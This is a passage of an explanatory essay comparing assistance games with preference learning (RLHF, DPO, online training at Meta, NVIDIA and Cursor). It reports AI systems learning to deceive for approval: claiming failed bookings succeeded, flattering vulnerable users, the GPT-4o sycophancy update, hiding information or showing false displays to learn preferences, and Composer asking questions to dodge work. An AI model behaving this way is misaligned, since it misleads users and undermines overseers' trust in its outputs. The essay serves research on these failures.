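The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from learning to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. The model instead learned to ask whether the user really wanted to make the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch.

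Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users in the therapy task were vulnerable, the trained model's scores matched the initial model's. A benchmark with few such users has few chances to elicit the behavior the model learned.

The experiments included no real users, and the researchers acknowledge that their simulation of the advice task is unrealistic. The results therefore show what training does when ratings are exploitable, but not how many people give such ratings. Paid raters should be harder to exploit individually because the model usually has no information about them, but it can still learn tricks that work on most raters.

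Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) cite this finding in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* as a reason to stop optimising averages. They start from the kind of equilibrium that Ye and colleagues looked for, in which a policy does at least as well as any rival, but replace a response's average win rate with a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight. Suppose one response wins 60% of comparisons against every rival, while another wins 90% against half of them and 30% against the rest. Both average 60%, but the first scores better on the new measure. In their experiments, safety improved without a significant fall in the overall win rate.

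Their main version guards against bad results across rival responses, though the method can also do this across groups of raters. Neither would be enough for the therapy task, because the vulnerable users there approve of the harmful answers. Their ratings are among the highest the model receives, so someone else would have to identify the harm.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines such sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24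 hours.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also thought that the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI described no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from those of the other changes.

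OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it largely for that reason. The trial used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Users' approval had helped train the model, and OpenAI then used it to judge whether the training had worked, so an answer that won approval without deserving it could pass both times.

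OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and block releases over behavioural problems even when trials with users look good. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret an answer they liked at first, but it helps less when the assistant has changed what satisfies them, as with the user who lost interest in writing her own reports.

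### Whether a shared reward removes the incentive to deceive

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance removes the incentive to deceive, but their argument depends on the assistant treating approval only as evidence about the person's goal.

Suppose a writer shows her drafts to an assistant that assigns equal probability to her wanting praise and her wanting frank criticism. Praise gets a thumbs-up 90% of the time whichever she wants, because nearly everyone enjoys it. If the assistant accounts for this, its probability that she wants praise stays at 0.5 after a thumbs-up. It therefore gains nothing by praising her for the sake of the rating, whereas a system that maximised thumbs-ups would keep praising her.

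The argument assumes that the assistant has a correct model of the person. Suppose the assistant assumes that writers who want criticism approve of praise only 20% of the time. One thumbs-up for praise from a writer then raises its estimated probability that she wants praise to 0.82, and three raise it to 0.99. The assistant ends up flattering her, with much the same result for her as if it had an incentive to mislead her.

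The prior must also include the true goal, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. If the writer wants to know whether to abandon the book, but the assistant assumes she wants either praise or criticism, it will never learn her goal, however many ratings she gives.

Finally, the assistant must follow an optimal policy, and in practice developers have to train one. They cannot observe the true reward, and if they train on ratings instead, they create the same incentive as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. Calculating the policy directly is also infeasible in general, because finding an optimal pair of policies is NEXP-hard when neither player sees the whole situation. No algorithm can solve a NEXP-hard problem efficiently in every case.

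### When an optimal assistant hides information

Even an optimal assistant that shares the person's reward may hide information from her. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which the person and the assistant may each see only part of the situation. It defines an action as interfering with observation if another action would have the same effect on the world and the immediate reward but give the person strictly more information.

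The first example favours assistance. An assistant installs software on a remote machine, and the installation works half the time. Before installing, the assistant can turn on a log that shows whether it worked. The person then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if the installation worked and –2 if it failed. Without the log, running the experiment is worth –0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With the log, she runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore turns on the log, even though half the time this reveals a failure. By contrast, earlier work had shown that RLHF can give a system an incentive to hide error messages to get better feedback.

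Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere if the person also plays optimally. They identify three situations in which interference can help.

Hiding information may be the only way an assistant can communicate something it knows. Suppose a person asks for a list of the available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which work with her other software. If it can only remove entries from the list, it should remove the incompatible ones. This deletes true information about which versions are available, but leads her to a version that works.

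The assistant may also interfere to learn what the person wants. In another example, a person chooses between two computers. She cares a lot whether a machine specialises in graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only slightly about the make of chip. Both computers have ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only the slight preference. If the assistant makes one look like a graphics machine, it learns her stronger preference and can use it when it later chooses for her. Of the three, this comes closest to everyday deception, because the assistant shows her something false to see how she reacts.

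The third reason is that people make mistakes. A person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse is worth 0, and the better is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, leaving an expected value of 4. If she chooses the better option with probability $\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the difference in expected value, her average reward is

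$$4\,\sigma(4)\approx3.93$$

with the summary and

$$\tfrac12\big(\sigma(1)+7\,\sigma(7)\big)\approx3.86$$

with the manual. The assistant should therefore withhold the manual. The result depends on this formula for mistakes. The manual does worse because people err more often when they know that little is at stake, and the formula takes no account of the manual's length.

Emmons and colleagues also give reasons to find this less alarming. If the assistant can tell her which versions are compatible, some optimal pair of policies involves no hidden entries. If she can state her preferences, the assistant doesn't need false displays. But they caution that messages take time to read and that people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other. Communication also doesn't address the incentive that comes from people's mistakes.

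Someone who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions can learn from the shortened list which versions will work, which she could not learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that every such game has an optimal pair of policies without interference, if interference is judged over the assistant's whole policy instead of each action.

They use the term "interference" instead of "deception" because someone who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate, though less certain, beliefs about the world. This holds even if the policy changes between games, as long as that person knows the rule by which it changes. Users of a chatbot that developers keep retraining seldom know the policy or the rule. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not announced the April update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that it had included too little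 information in its release notes.

### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues combine assistance with online learning most directly, in work presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. In their model, a person and an assistant play $T$ rounds of a simple game, and each round is a whole episode. In round $t$, the person learns her current wish $\theta^{(t)}$ and acts. The assistant sees her action, but not her wish, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, which the assistant observes.

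The assistant does not have time to work out her wish by asking questions. What the two learn over the rounds is a way of working together, in which her actions come to mean something to the assistant. Her policy $\pi_H$ maps each wish to an action, and the assistant's policy $\pi_A$ maps each action to a response. Assistance regret compares their total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same wishes:

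$$R_T^{\alpha}=\alpha\max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r\big(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta^{(t)}\big)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r\big(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)};\theta^{(t)}\big).$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets how much of the best pair's reward the players must match. This benchmark includes the person's policy, so the players can fall short if she communicates badly or if the assistant responds badly. In the RLHF guarantees described earlier, the benchmark is the best policy for the model alone.

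The main theorem gives learning algorithms for both players whose regret grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$ when $\alpha=1-1/e$, or about 0.63. If the best pair would earn 90 points per 100 rounds, the players eventually earn at least about 57. The average shortfall from that level shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

The person's algorithm uses all her earlier wishes to calculate a good plan for both players, and she plays her half of it. The assistant does not see the plan. It keeps a separate learner for each action she can take, and each learns from the rewards which response works best. The assistant has to adapt whenever her plan changes, and the method works because these changes are rare and the assistant adapts quickly. If the two agree in advance on a code for communicating a new plan through a series of actions, the regret grows only as about $\sqrt{T}$,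 so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the average regret per round.

The 63% limit comes from the difficulty of the calculation. Suppose a person has ten buttons that each trigger one response, and each response satisfies some of the wishes she might have. Choosing the ten responses that together satisfy as many wishes as possible is known to be hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this difficulty to prove that, if a widely held conjecture about computation is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% in every assistance game. An optimal policy is therefore a demanding assumption even when each player acts only once per round.

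The theorem describes the stronger form of property 4, since the person and the assistant adapt to each other. But it holds only if the person follows the prescribed algorithm, which few real people would do, and the assistant sees the true reward after every round. If the assistant saw a thumbs-up instead, the guarantee would apply to thumbs-ups, and the problem of influencing the judge would return.

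Her wishes may change from round to round, but the theorem requires the whole sequence to be fixed before play begins. If her wishes can depend on what the players do, the average shortfall from the best pair may never disappear. The proof uses a game with three possible wishes and two signals, in which the players score 1 whenever the assistant identifies the wish. The rarest wish comes up in at most a third of the rounds, so a pair that ignores it succeeds at least two thirds of the time. An opponent who watches the play can always pick a wish that the players have at most a one-half chance of communicating. The players therefore score, on average, at least one sixth of a point per round less than the best pair, however long they play.

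That proof compares the players' reward with the full reward of the best pair. If the benchmark is instead 63% of that reward, the three-wish game leaves no gap, because 0.63 of two thirds is less than one half. With five or more wishes and one fewer signal than wishes, the same argument still leaves a small gap.

The opponent in this proof always chooses the least convenient wish, which people have no reason to do. The result therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every way wishes might react to the assistant, but a guarantee for milder reactions may still be possible. Regret would then also need a different definition, because the current definition evaluates the best pair only on the wishes that actually arose, not on those that would have arisen if the assistant had behaved differently. Under the current definition, an assistant that made people easier to please could have low regret.

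## What the success of these methods says about assistance

Developers trained today's chat assistants largely on comparisons of responses, not through assistance games. Some researchers take the success of these systems as a sign that the assistance paradigm was a mistake. Whether they are right depends first on what developers did, which some developers have described in detail.

### Rounds of human feedback at Meta

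For *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model and marked how strongly they preferred their choice. Meta collected these comparisons in weekly batches and used them to train five successive versions of the chat model, gathering new labels each time so that the reward model stayed accurate on the latest version's responses.

New rounds could also undo earlier gains. The third version learned only from responses from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. The team then added the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data, which largely solved the problem.

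*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new comparisons. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but mainly used the latest batches for DPO. It also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less computation for large models and worked better. As the model improved, the team gave annotators harder prompts in the areas where the model lagged. Property 3 requires the assistant to work out which information is worth seeking, but Meta's staff did this.

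Llama 3's annotators graded each preference on a four-level scale, and Meta discarded pairs in which the preferred response was only slightly or marginally better. This filter could restore some of the information that a plain comparison loses about how much each choice matters to users. In the earlier example, 60% of users want a brief answer and lose only 0.1 if the assistant asks first, while the other 40% gain 0.9. If raters compared whole conversations, the filter would probably drop the majority's weak preferences and keep the minority's strong ones, so asking first would be preferred in the remaining data.

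But Meta's annotators compared responses at every turn of a conversation. If they judged only the next message, the question would be worth –0.1 to all of them. The brief answer would be worth 1 to those who want brevity and 0 to those who want detail, so the first group would strongly prefer it to the question and the second would slightly prefer it. The filter would then keep only comparisons in which the annotator rejected the question.

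Even in 2024, some feedback came from sources other than human judgements. Meta found it largely impractical to have people annotate very long documents, so it relied mostly on synthetic examples of them. It also generated more than 2.7 million synthetic examples for programming. Training the largest model on its own code did not help at first and sometimes made it worse. Meta then ran the code, returned any errors to the model for correction, and kept only the conversations that passed every check.

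### Reward models in recent recipes

More recent reports describe preference learning as one stage among several, often with a model as the judge. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a reward model that reasons in writing about two responses before it scores them. The training data were some synthetic safety data and two existing sets of human preferences, one of which consists of votes by visitors to the Arena website. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the same data for its RLHF stage, which it combines with reinforcement learning on automatically checked rewards. This is two-phase reward learning because people made their judgements before that stage began, although the policy writes new responses throughout it.

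Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) uses online DPO after reinforcement learning to improve the model's conversation. A reward model scores the responses after the developers remove the model's written reasoning.

*Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar loop for a model that handles text and images. Its reward model gives the probability $p$ that one response is better, and the loss weights both possible outcomes by it. In the simplest form of such a loss, each pair contributes

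$$-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d),$$

where $d=\beta(h_1-h_2)$ is the difference that DPO normally tries to increase. This is smallest when $\sigma(d)=p$, so a 55% preference gives a target of about 0.2 for $d$. With a plain winner and loser, the loss from one pair would keep pushing $d$ upwards without limit.

The softer target still has a large effect on behaviour. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Meta used for Llama 3, two responses that were equally common before training end up with shares of 88% and 12%. The reward model's uncertainty moderates the training, but it doesn't lead the policy to find out which response a particular user would prefer.

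### Training on what users do

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on the behaviour of its users. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes the method. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which she can accept with one key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has plenty of data on what people accept.

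In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it has an expected reward of

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

so the model should stay silent whenever $p$ is below one quarter. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher. Suppose that users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before. They would now accept about 30 of 79, so they would get just as much useful help with 49 unwanted suggestions in place of 70.

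The rule resembles that of the Minecraft assistant, which gains from placing a block only if the block is more likely to be right than wrong. Tab's uncertainty about what a particular programmer intends changes what it does, which is part of property 2. But Tab cannot ask her what she intends, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next step, so her rejection of a suggestion cannot update the model's weights in time to affect her current edit.

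Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) that they can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a test with users, the improved model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

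These gains are small, and simulated programming environments are still the main way to train such models. Jackson and colleagues turned to live data because they find a computer much easier to simulate than the person using it. Suh and colleagues compared simulators and found that the choice of simulator mattered most where success depended on understanding the user, which supports this view.

Live training also taught Composer to ask clarifying questions, as one might expect from assistance, but for the wrong reason. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions. Jackson and colleagues do want it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in their reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and Composer made fewer and fewer edits. They noticed the decline and changed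 the reward. In an assistance game with the right reward, an assistant can't gain by asking questions to avoid the work.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get things done. This is more plausible for code, which a user can run, than for the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which users in a trial seemed to like. Jackson and colleagues also expect agents to work for hours between messages. Users would then give feedback less often, but on finished work, which is closer to what an assistance game rewards.

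### The argument from success

The case against assistance can be set out in three steps.

1. Preference learning won in practice.
2. Methods win in practice because they suit the problem.
3. So assistance was the wrong theory.

The first premise needs narrowing. The table shows where the feedback came from in each of the systems above.

| System | Source of feedback in preference training | New human judgements |
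|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | Annotators, through a reward model | Weekly batches, five versions of the model |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Annotators | Six rounds |
| Cursor Tab (2025) | Users' acceptances and rejections | Every 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (2025), Nemotron-Cascade 2 (2026) | Reward model trained on existing preference data | None during the RLHF stage |
| Ministral 3 (2026), Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium (2026) | Reward model | None during the online DPO stage |
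| Composer (2026) | Users' responses, alongside simulated tasks | About every five hours |

Learning from preferences in some form is common, but repeatedly collecting human judgements is less so. By 2026, some developers were applying old judgements to new responses and using automatic checks for much of the remaining training. NVIDIA's recipes omit both iterated human feedback and assistance, so if omission counted against a method, it would count against both.

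Most of these reports also come from companies that publish their models' weights. The reports don't show how much OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now rely on new human comparisons for their largest models, so they can't support a claim about the whole industry. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain said in 2025 that most other providers used static datasets or paid labellers and released a new model every few months, but they were describing their competitors.

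Saying that preference learning "won" also implies that it was tested against assistance, and nobody has done that at scale. Meta collected 1.4 million preference comparisons for a single family of models, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions in the largest test of an assistance game.

### Why preference learning spread

The second premise leaves out other reasons for a method's success, such as preference learning being easier to compute. DPO needs two responses and a label, while solving an assistance game exactly requires tracking how every action might change the assistant's belief. Meta's reasons for preferring DPO to PPO show that computation also affected the choice among preference methods. This explanation fits the record well, but being practical is a real merit, and a developer who has to release a product is right to prefer a method they can run.

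Preference learning has also succeeded partly because its labels are cheap. An annotator can compare two responses without having a goal of her own, while assistance training needs people, or good simulations of people, pursuing a goal through a whole episode. This advantage may not last, because products like Cursor's record people working on their own tasks and reacting to an assistant's help, which is the kind of evidence an assistance game uses. Companies with many users now have plenty of this data, although the goal behind each action remains hidden.

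Developers also tend to measure what preference learning improves. *Ministral 3* and *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* report results on Arena-Hard, which grades one response to one prompt, so a model that asked a useful question would get no credit for the better answer that followed. The choice of benchmark explains less of these methods' commercial success, because real users can abandon an assistant that misunderstands them. If asking questions helped much in ordinary use, product tests like Cursor's should have shown some of the benefit by now.

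The best defence of the premise is that uncertainty about the user may matter little for most requests. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning dates from 2016, when the most impressive AI systems played games and had almost no information about people. A modern language model starts with a lot of information about what a person making a given request probably wants.

Suppose 5% of requests are as ambiguous as the one about brief and detailed answers, where asking raises the average value from 0.6 to 0.9. Learning to ask in those cases gains $0.05\times0.3=0.015$ per request. Improving the answers to the other requests by 0.02 gains $0.95\times0.02=0.019$, so a developer could sensibly do that first. The order changes when mistakes do more harm. If the ambiguous 5% were like the request to tidy a folder, where asking about the old drafts was worth 0.5, learning to ask would gain 0.025.

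Preference learning may have suited short conversations with a capable language model, in which a user can correct a wrong guess. Its success there is weaker evidence about how well it would suit agents that act for hours and may do something their user cannot reverse.

### Whether assistance failed as an algorithm

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because commercial success is evidence mainly about algorithms. Assistance games can be an algorithm for training or running a system, but they can also be a standard that describes how a good assistant would behave, however its developers built it.

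As an algorithm, assistance has had little influence on the large models described here. Lawrence Chan, first author on *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, wrote in 2026 that formalisms of this kind had never really caught on. He thinks they were too hard to apply directly to large models and complicated settings. By 2022, he notes, the default was RLHF, which doesn't have a person acting alongside the system or explicitly model people's uncertainty about their own preferences.

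In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan still thinks it is important to model people who are learning what they want, but he finds it far from obvious how to build this into a working algorithm. The bandit paper avoided the difficulty by leaving the solution to black-box optimisation. He thinks the paper would have been much stronger with a simple application to real human data.

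In an ordinary assistance game, the robot needs a belief about the person's reward. In the bandit project, the person had her own belief about the reward, so the robot needed a belief about her belief. Standard solvers that track such beliefs explicitly scaled very badly, so Chan trained a recurrent network with PPO in simulation. He recalls that this approach was novel then and is fairly standard now.

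An assistance game can therefore serve as the design for a training environment without anyone calculating an exact belief, roughly as it does for AssistanceZero and CollabLLM. This makes the computational objection to assistance games weaker than it was in 2019, though the training environment still needs a realistic simulated person.

*Scalably Solving Assistance Games* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents assistance as a promising alternative to RLHF for training. It names two obstacles: the decision problems are intractable, and human users are hard to model accurately. Chan shares much of this diagnosis. The paper's Minecraft results show that a better algorithm can reduce the first obstacle in a game with a known blueprint, but Chan's doubts were about large models and less tidy settings.

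Rohin Shah raised a different problem in comments from the early 2020s. Deep learning searches for a program that does well in training, and the intelligent behaviour comes from the program it finds. For assistance to provide safety, that program would have to stay uncertain about what people want and learn from their behaviour. But training constrains only what the program does on the training inputs. Many programs would do well on those inputs, and some of them would not reason in this way.

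Throughout training, two assistants might each ask a user before deleting files. One asks because it is unsure what she wants, and the other follows a habit of asking whenever the word "delete" appears. If a later task involves overwriting files instead, only the first has a reason to ask. Training in an assistance game rewards useful questions, but it doesn't guarantee which of the two assistants a developer gets.

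This is a serious limit on assistance as an algorithm, but it does not favour preference learning. A developer who trains on comparisons has just as little control over the reasoning behind the responses that raters prefer. Shah said he would have been keen to push assistance games forward if advanced AI had seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search.

### Whether it failed as a standard

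Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the original work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, made only modest claims for the algorithm in a June 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, and the training recipes of the following years are consistent with them. He called assistance games an analytical tool "first and foremost". He thought developers could build near-term systems as solutions to assistance games and that this would have benefits. But he did not claim that doing so would reduce the risk of a catastrophe from far more advanced AI, because the available inference methods could not track the necessary uncertainty.

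He described assistance games as a way to work out how well a person and a robot do if one follows strategy X and the other follows strategy Y. In RLHF, the person's strategy is to compare responses, and the system's is to maximise a score fitted to her choices. Assistance games can then show how much the pair loses compared with using other strategies, such as the 0.3 that users lose on average when an assistant answers briefly without asking. On this view, assistance games are a way to evaluate RLHF, and the argument from success wrongly treats the two as competitors.

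Hadfield-Menell also pointed out that developers outside academic research keep collecting data, training and adjusting their systems as goals and circumstances change. He wanted the mathematics to include this continuing oversight from the start. Repeated rounds of feedback are an example of this practice. In his broader account, the developers are themselves players in an assistance game because they choose data with the system's future behaviour in mind, as Meta's staff did when they changed the prompts for each new model.

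Shah made a similar distinction in 2021. He liked assistance games as a way to think about how large neural networks should behave once people are using them. He found it less clear what the games imply for training, where he expected a person to take part in only a minority of cases. In 2023 he separated the question of what an AI system should do from the question of how to make it do that. Assistance is an answer to the first question and deep learning to the second, so a developer can use deep learning to solve an assistance game. He considered the second question more pressing and called himself mildly against further work on assistance games, but he rejected the claim that they were irrelevant.

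He also counted the form of ChatGPT and similar products as a successful prediction, because they behave more like assistants than like autonomous agents, but he doubted that research on assistance had done much to cause this. Chatbots wait for requests and respond to corrections, as an assistance game would suggest, but companies had commercial reasons to sell products that do so. Chatbots also don't always behave as good assistants would. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that recent reasoning models seldom asked about ambiguous questions, even though they could benefit from asking.

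Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, took the opposite view in 2023. According to a colleague who disagreed with him, Turner believed with moderate confidence that assistance games are mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning. The colleague gave no reasons for Turner's view, so it is hard to tell whether Turner meant the algorithm, the standard or both.

Chan's second criticism does concern the standard. Besides finding the formalisms hard to apply, he wrote in 2026 that they were not very fruitful conceptually, and that people had largely stopped studying them for good reason. A standard can be true but unfruitful if researchers would have reached the same conclusions without it. By his own account, some of the bandit paper's results were obvious. He considers its main contribution the proof that a robot can do lasting harm by ignoring that a person is still learning her own preferences.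 If the robot always takes the option she seems to prefer, she may never try the one she would have liked best.

That result counts in the theory's favour, since a model of fixed preferences cannot express it. The findings of Emmons and colleagues about when an optimal assistant hides information, which are neither obvious nor reassuring, also count in its favour. But most such results come from small invented examples, and few have changed how anyone trains a large model.

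Some researchers still work on assistance. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents*, an entry in a catalogue of AI safety research, lists five recent papers, including those on AssistanceZero and observation interference. In *A decision theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (2026), Oulasvirta uses a closely related model to describe recommendation engines, adaptive systems and intelligent assistants. Oulasvirta argues that research on these products lacks a shared conceptual foundation and that a model with two decision makers can supply a common vocabulary, which would make it a standard outside the field that produced it. The literature on assistance is still small compared with the literature on preference learning.

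Composer's clarifying questions show that a standard for judging assistance can be useful even when the algorithm is ordinary reinforcement learning. Composer would have appeared to improve if Cursor's team had only counted its questions. Instead, the team checked whether asking helped users complete their tasks, saw that it often did not, and rewrote the reward. They did not need an assistance game to notice this, which supports Chan's doubt about how much the formalism adds. But they were testing the value of information, which the original reward did not include.

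A standard can also be wrong about what people need. Shah has warned that an assistant with a slightly wrong model of how behaviour reflects wishes might settle on a slightly wrong reward and pursue it with serious consequences, though he was unsure how easily this would happen. The usual assumption that the person has a fixed goal and already knows it may also be false. Preference learning shares this weakness, and its commercial success doesn't show that people's wishes are fixed.
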